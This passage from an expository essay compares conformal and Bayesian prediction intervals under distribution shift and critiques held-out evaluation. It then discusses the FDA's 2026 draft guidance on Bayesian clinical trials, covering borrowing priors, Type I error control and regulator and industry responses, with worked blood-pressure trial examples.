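- The new cases lay outside it or came from a different regime. For example, the methods learned from concrete up to 28 days old and predicted the strength of older concrete.

Under the first condition, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every data set. Under the third, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent difference in how those methods ranked, although a test on seven data sets has little power to detect one. Some Gaussian-process intervals covered every outcome, but only because they were twice as wide as the entire range of outcomes.

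The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, corrects for a changed population by weighting each past error by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a case in the new population divided by its probability in the old one. If the new cases lie outside the old range, the past errors contain no relevant information, and the method should return an infinite interval. It did so for 85% of cases under the third condition. Where the interval was finite, coverage was near 95% for most cases but only 67% for the few concrete specimens. An engineer may prefer an infinite interval to a wrong one, but will still have to estimate the concrete's strength some other way.

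Bayesian methods were no safer here than the others. A Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the data, but its prior determines how quickly. Choosing that prior by how well it performed on the training range changed coverage outside the range by up to 47 percentage points, sometimes for the worse.

### Success on held-out data

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a method by holding out part of the data and testing the method's predictions on it. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, argue that such tests "cannot yield generalizable lessons". A held-out test evaluates an algorithm trained on one sample, and another sample from the same population might have produced a much worse algorithm. More importantly, the people or events being predicted may come from a different population.

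In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that the criterion for a good model is its accuracy on test data. David Cox, also a statistician, replied that this approach might be best when the new cases are like the old ones. He added, and Breiman agreed, that under quite different conditions prediction becomes more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

Lawal and colleagues provide evidence for the objection. They tuned each method on part of the training data and recorded how much this improved its intervals on held-out cases. The improvements carried over to new cases from the same range, and to new cases concentrated towards one end of it. For cases outside the range, the correlation between the improvement on held-out cases and the improvement on the new ones was 0.04.

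Dominitz and Manski want to replace these tests with Wald's decision theory. A forecaster would list every population that might have produced the data and every population that might need a prediction. For each possible pair of populations, the forecaster would calculate each method's average performance across the samples that might have been drawn. Dominitz and Manski favour the method with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the average shortfall from the best possible decision for a given pair. This procedure is frequentist and needs no prior.

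The method still needs a list of possible futures, and the result can depend heavily on what is on it. If the list includes very strange futures, they may determine which method looks best, and if it leaves out the real one, the guarantee fails. The exact calculation is also often too difficult, as Dominitz and Manski acknowledge. A Bayesian would also have to give each future a probability. An engineer who has tested only 28-day concrete can't get the list or the probabilities from held-out specimens of the same age, and has to use what is known about how concrete hardens.

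## How drug trials combine the two

An engineer with no old concrete to test has to rely on outside knowledge, but a drug regulator can require a new trial. If Neyman–Pearson tests have a clear advantage anywhere, it should be in drug trials. They are the usual standard for drug approval, but in January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting companies depart from that standard in some trials.

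The FDA makes the proposal in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), where it also describes the usual standard. Trials analysed by frequentist methods almost always limit the one-sided Type I error rate to 2.5%, and they conventionally have 80% or 90% power. The blood-pressure trial with 85 patients in each arm meets both criteria. It succeeds if the drug group does better by about 0.30 standard deviations.

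The 2.5% limit applies to all the trial's main outcomes together. If a trial tested two independent outcomes at 2.5% each, a useless drug would have a 4.9% chance of succeeding on at least one of them. Testing each at 1.25% would keep that chance below 2.5%.

The guidance doesn't bind companies or the FDA. The FDA asked for comments by 13 March 2026, and *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still called the guidance a draft on 5 June.

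### Success as a probability

According to the FDA, a Bayesian trial usually defines success as

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the threshold that the posterior probability must exceed. With a uniform prior, a = 0 and c = 0.975, the rule is the same as the one-sided test at 2.5%. Raising a to 0.2 standard deviations makes the trial much harder to pass. The drug group would have to do better by 0.50 standard deviations, so a drug that truly improves blood pressure by 0.5 standard deviations would succeed only half the time.

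The FDA describes three ways to set these thresholds. In one, a company chooses c so that the Type I error rate stays at 2.5%. For example, if the investigators plan to analyse the results halfway through and at the end, Pocock's figures imply a c of about 0.985 at both analyses. The FDA thinks this approach suits trials with uninformative priors and trials that use Bayesian calculations to manage a complicated design rather than to bring in outside evidence.

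Lucinda Billingham of the University of Birmingham described such a design at the European Medicines Agency's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025). The Glo-BNHL trial tests new drugs in children with a rare lymphoma that has returned or resisted treatment, and only about 30 such patients a year are available worldwide. A drug passes the first stage if, after 15 patients, the probability that its response rate exceeds a target is above 0.80. After 30 patients, this probability must be above 0.95. The prior contains very little information, and the designers checked that the rule controls the Type I error rate.

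The company and the FDA can instead interpret the posterior directly. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, a posterior probability of 0.98 that the drug works means there is a 2% chance that it doesn't. They then have to decide whether 2% is small enough for this disease. The FDA considers this approach suitable for trials that use outside evidence, provided the prior represents all of that evidence fairly.

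The third way is to weigh benefits, risks and losses. If approving a useless drug is k times as bad as rejecting a good one, approval has the lower expected loss when the probability that the drug works is above k/(k + 1). A c of 0.975 therefore implies that approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as rejecting a good one. For a fatal disease with no treatment, a regulator might set k at 4 and approve a drug whose probability of working is above 0.8.

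This method follows most directly from decision theory, but the FDA describes it only briefly. In a post on Gelman's blog, Witold Więcek, who works on policy analysis at the University of Chicago, welcomed the method's inclusion but found it hard to imagine a company reading that description and confidently building a trial around it.

### Two kinds of false positive

The FDA points out that "false positive" has a different meaning in each framework. Frequentists measure how often ineffective drugs succeed in trials, while Bayesians measure the proportion of successful drugs that are ineffective, which is the false discovery rate.

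With a Type I error rate (α) of 2.5% and a power of 90%, 2.7% of successful trials are false positives if half the drugs tested work, and 20% are if only one in ten does. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, therefore objects to calling α the probability of making an error. It is calculated by assuming that the drug does nothing, which nobody running the trial can know.

When a trial doesn't have to meet a Type I error rate, the FDA suggests simulating many trials and calculating what share of the successes involved a drug that works. That share depends on which drugs the simulation includes, so the FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which generate the simulated drugs. A reviewer who thinks the company is too optimistic can generate drugs from a pessimistic design prior and analyse the simulated trials with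 the company's prior. The number of wrong decisions shows how badly the company's prior would perform if the reviewer's were right, though it doesn't settle which prior is right.

### Borrowing from an earlier trial

The FDA uses Rebyota as its example of a drug whose main trial drew on data from an earlier one. Rebyota is a faecal microbiota transplant that prevents the return of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, often after antibiotics. Its maker ran a phase 3 trial, the large kind on which approval usually depends, and randomly assigned patients to Rebyota or a placebo. The primary analysis used a Bayesian model to combine the results with those of an earlier placebo-controlled phase 2 trial. The FDA, which approved Rebyota in 2022, reports that this analysis supported the drug's effectiveness.

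A simpler example shows how borrowing affects the error rates. Suppose the company ran a smaller trial before the blood-pressure trial, with 32 patients in each arm, and the drug group did better by 0.5 standard deviations. The standard error was √(2/32), or 0.25. The company can turn this result into a prior for the new trial by using a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

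It can also discount the earlier result. One method, the power prior, counts each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. The table shows what happens if the new trial has 85 patients in each arm and succeeds when the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 0.975.

| Weight on each earlier patient | Prior probability that the drug helps | Difference the new trial must show | Type I error rate | Power if the true improvement is 0.5 | c that would restore a 2.5% rate |
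|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | – | 0.30 | 2.5% | 90% | 0.975 |
| One half | 0.92 | 0.23 | 6.4% | 96% | 0.991 |
| Full | 0.98 | 0.16 | 14.2% | 99% | 0.997 |

If the earlier data get full weight, the drug passes before the new trial enrols anyone, because the prior probability of 0.977 is already above the 0.975 threshold. The FDA warns that this often happens when companies use results from adults to get a drug approved for children. At full weight, the adult data would meet the usual criteria on their own and could outweigh whatever the children's trial found.

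In the last column, the regulator allows borrowing but still insists on a Type I error rate of 2.5%. The company must then raise c until the new trial again needs a difference of 0.30. At that point the Bayesian rule accepts and rejects the same results as the ordinary test, so the earlier trial does not affect the decision.

Annette Kopp-Schneider of the German Cancer Research Center told the EMA workshop that whenever a uniformly most powerful test exists, no method of borrowing can increase power at the same Type I error rate. The FDA describes trials that constrain the Type I error rate in this way as using Bayesian analysis within an "overall frequentist inferential framework". A prior can still affect the decision in problems where no single test is best.

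### Which trials to repeat

The 14.2% in the table is calculated with the earlier result held fixed. If we instead repeat both trials with a useless drug, the pooled analysis succeeds only 2.5% of the time. When the true improvement is 0.5, it succeeds 97% of the time, because it has 117 patients in each arm instead of 85. Measured this way, borrowing increases power without increasing the Type I error rate.

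This may explain an apparent conflict at the workshop. Simon Wandel and Anastasia Lesogor said that borrowing from related trials could raise the power to detect a reduction in cardiovascular deaths from about 50% to about 79% without inflating the Type I error rate. Their claim and Kopp-Schneider's can both be true if they refer to different repetitions. Lehmann pointed out that Neyman and Pearson's theory doesn't determine which repetitions to use.

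A regulator has reason to prefer the less favorable figure. Companies usually pay for a large trial because a small one went well, so the ineffective drugs that reach one are disproportionately those that had good results by chance in the small trial.

The FDA nevertheless advises against using the Type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows from earlier results. Its first reason is that calculating what would happen if the drug had no effect is inconsistent with a prior that assumes it has one. Its second is that some methods borrow less when the new results disagree with the earlier ones, which limits the harm from borrowing.

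A mixture prior is one such method. Suppose the company gives equal weight to the earlier trial's result and to a vague bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the new trial also shows an improvement of 0.5, the weight on the earlier result rises to 80%. If it shows no difference, the weight falls only to 45%, and if the drug group does 0.2 worse, it falls to 17%. The protection is therefore gradual, and it is weakest when the new trial finds little or no effect, which is when a regulator most needs it.

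The FDA's first reason is also less convincing than it sounds. The prior might be wrong, so a regulator wants to know what happens if the drug does nothing. The FDA seems to accept this elsewhere in the guidance, where it asks companies to simulate a range of effects that conflict with the prior, including no effect.

### Two diabetes drugs in children

The DINAMO trial tested the drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin in children and adolescents with type 2 diabetes. Blood-sugar results varied so much between patients that the trial risked having too little power. Its investigators added a Bayesian analysis that also used data from adults and from children's trials of similar drugs. They limited the weight of this outside data so that it wouldn't overwhelm the small trial's own results.

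The ordinary test found a significant effect for empagliflozin but not for linagliptin. The Bayesian analysis reported at the EMA workshop, which included the borrowed data, put the probability of a benefit above 0.999 for empagliflozin and at 0.982 for linagliptin. Linagliptin would thus have passed a threshold of 0.975. The investigators used the Bayesian analysis only as supporting evidence.

Whether 0.982 is believable depends on how much children resemble adults, and neither framework can establish that. FDA reviewers judged that the disease works similarly in both groups, so the adult data were relevant. But James Travis of the FDA said that children in an earlier diabetes trial had responded differently to the placebo, and that the most difficult thing to determine was how much to borrow.

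The American Academy of Pediatrics wants the FDA to treat children of different ages differently, and suggests that adult data may be more relevant to patients who are at least 13 or weigh more than 40 kilograms (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*). In de Finetti's terms, this is a judgement about which patients are exchangeable.

### The chance that a trial succeeds

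Before paying for a trial, a company also needs to forecast whether it will succeed. A trial with 90% power has a 90% chance of success only if the drug works as well as the company assumed. The company doesn't know whether it will, so it should average the power over a prior for the effect. The FDA calls this average Bayesian power.

Suppose the company's prior for the improvement in blood pressure is the smaller trial's result, a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation half as large. The calculation has three steps.

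1. An improvement of 0.5 is 3.26 standard errors in the new trial. The company therefore expects a result of 3.26 standard errors, and the trial succeeds if the result is above 1.96.
2. The result could differ from 3.26 because of chance in the new trial, which has a standard deviation of 1 standard error, or because the true improvement isn't 0.5. The second uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.25, or 1.63 standard errors. Together they have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.63²) = 1.91.
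3. The cutoff is 1.30 standard errors below the expected result, which is 0.68 of these combined standard deviations. A bell curve has about 75% of its probability above that point.

The chance of success is therefore 75%, not 90%. The prior makes the true improvement equally likely to be above or below 0.5, but a shortfall lowers the power more than an equal excess raises it. The power is 99.8% at an improvement of 0.75 and 37% at 0.25.

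Recruiting more patients helps less than one would expect from the power. With 170 patients in each arm, the power at an effect of 0.5 is 99.6%, but the chance of success is only 85%. Even with unlimited patients, the chance of success couldn't exceed 97.7%, because the prior gives a 2.3% chance that the drug has no benefit or does harm.

Here the company makes a Bayesian forecast about a Neyman–Pearson test. The two methods don't conflict because the company uses its prior to decide whether to spend its own money, and the regulator doesn't have to believe that prior. If the company is too optimistic, it will waste money on a trial that fails, but a useless drug will still have only a 2.5% chance of passing.

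### A look that never happened

Harrell (2023) thinks combining the methods in a trial's success criterion is a mistake. In *Wedding Bayesian and Frequentist Designs Created a Mess*, he describes a trial of Alair, a device that treats severe asthma by destroying some of the muscle in the airways. The company testing the device randomly assigned 297 patients to the treatment or a sham procedure. It used a flat prior and planned to declare success if the probability of a benefit passed 0.99 at an interim analysis or 0.964 at the end. Its statisticians chose these thresholds to keep the overall Type I error rate at 5%.

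Patients enrolled so quickly that there was no time for the interim analysis. The final probability was 0.96, which was below the required threshold, so the trial missed its main target. If the company had planned only one analysis, the threshold would have been 0.95 and the trial would have succeeded on the same data.

Harrell concludes that the trial failed solely because of an interim analysis that never happened. This is a strong objection to the company's plan, but a weaker one to error rates in general. The investigators skipped the interim analysis because enrolment was fast, not because of anything in the results, so a single analysis with a threshold of 0.95 would still have had a Type I error rate of 5%. The company could have planned in advance to lower the final threshold if the interim analysis didn't take place.

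Although the device missed its target, it had greatly reduced emergency-room visits, and the FDA's advisory committee voted 6–1 for approval with conditions. Harrell would prefer regulators to make this kind of judgement every time instead of deciding by a threshold.

Harrell also complains that error rates make trials inflexible. He thinks a company whose trial ends with a 0.93 probability of benefit should be free to recruit more patients, as long as it accepts that the probability may fall. In comments that Gelman published as *Frank Harrell on why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), Harrell adds that frequentist designs with several planned looks at the data are so cautious that they stop "way, way too late".

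The simulations of A/B tests showed what can go wrong if a company uses a flat prior and keeps extending its trial. Harrell also dislikes flat priors, and suggests either using a sceptical prior or requiring the benefit to be large enough to matter. The FDA also allows sceptical priors to control the Type I error rate.

Suppose the blood-pressure trial uses a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, and declares success if the probability that the drug works reaches 0.975 either halfway through or at the end. A useless drug then succeeds less than 1.6% of the time, with no separate correction for the extra look, but power falls to about 84%. A sceptical prior can't justify unlimited extensions by itself, because its influence fades as data accumulate and a useless drug will eventually pass.

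### Who chooses the prior

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) support the FDA's proposal. The FDA would no longer insist on Type I error control for informative priors, which they call a major break with the past. They agree with keeping the requirement for uninformative priors, because a Bayesian analysis then works much like a frequentist one and they see no compelling reason to change the standard.

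They propose that companies should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to see how much it affects the result. They note that companies already use prior information to choose a trial's sample size, and that the FDA already relies on informal clinical judgement. A survey they cite of 912 applications found that the FDA did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. They think a stated prior would be more transparent than unstated judgement.

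Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd were more wary in the same journal. They worry that Bayesian methods give up some of the benefits of randomisation, let companies insert their own priors, and depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. Gelman discusses these concerns in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026). He replies that Bayesian analysis relies on randomisation to justify the likelihood, that a bad prior is a reason for transparency, and that priors are based on evidence.

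Gelman also accepts the common view for clean trials with enough patients, precise measurements and few dropouts. In those trials, he says, a Bayesian analysis won't make much difference and "the classical confidence interval should be just fine". He thinks Bayesian methods help when data are noisy or biased, or when the question concerns a small subgroup. In these cases, the trial's design leaves the greatest need for outside knowledge.

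A reader of the post argues that the main problem with company priors is conflict of interest, not subjectivity, and that FDA staff should tell companies which prior to use. Gelman thinks companies may choose the prior if they can justify it, because they already choose the data model and the effect size for the power calculation. The comparison is imperfect because an optimistic effect size hurts the company by making its trial too small, while an optimistic prior makes a useless drug more likely to pass.

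The FDA asks companies to specify their priors in advance, account for unfavourable studies and justify leaving out any evidence. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) tells companies that the FDA is therefore doing more than allowing Bayesian methods.

Industry groups support the guidance but worry about the extra work. Al-Faruque reports that PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' association, warned that the documentation might discourage companies from using even uninformative priors, which need little justification. BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, asked the FDA to say when it expects companies to meet a Type I error rate and when this is optional. The drug company EMD Serono wanted clearer rules for interim analyses in trials without a Type I error rate, and suggested that companies state in advance how often they expect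 to look at the data.

Both industry groups also want the FDA to say plainly that Bayesian methods are not just for children and rare diseases. In the abstract of the talk *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), Harrell thinks the FDA already does. But for priors that borrow outside evidence, the FDA says only that it will consider other areas case by case. Więcek finds this unhelpful, since children's trials and rare diseases are where companies already use such priors.

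### The European position

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is further from accepting trials without Type I error control. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists questions for later guidance, including how to deal with the lack of such control when a trial borrows outside data, and which other error rates might be acceptable. Peter van de Ven of the Dutch medicines regulator had already asked in *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making* how to ensure that different approaches test drugs with equal severity.

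Speakers at the EMA workshop suggested replacing the usual Type I error rate with an average over the effects that a prior considers plausible. In the blood-pressure example with full borrowing, a drug with no effect succeeds 14.2% of the time. The rate averaged over all the harmful effects in the prior is about 6.5%, because harmful drugs seldom appear effective. This average describes the risk more completely, but a regulator who distrusts the prior has little reason to trust an average based on it.

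Participants discussed a case in which the FDA accepted a Bayesian result and the EMA did not, and suggested that the agencies differed in how far they trusted the prior information. Tobias Mielke described another case, in which regulators refused to let a company borrow survival data between trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, because they were concerned about differences between the patients, the treatments patients received afterwards and the risk of a false positive. Most of these concerns are about the borrowed data and would remain whatever statistical method the company used.

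The forum post *FDA Draft Guidance* (February 2026) criticises the EMA for treating Bayesian methods as needing special justification, whereas the FDA treats them as a coherent framework. The criticism may be premature, since the EMA's paper consists mostly of questions. China's regulator has moved faster than the EMA. It released guidance on Bayesian borrowing shortly after the FDA did, according to the RWE Collaborative (2026), a health-policy group at Duke University.

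The EMA plans to publish its final paper in June 2028. Until then, a company that wants to use one trial for approval in both the United States and Europe has good reason to keep the Type I error rate at 2.5%, even if the FDA would let it do otherwise. PhRMA has asked the FDA to work with other regulators on common rules.
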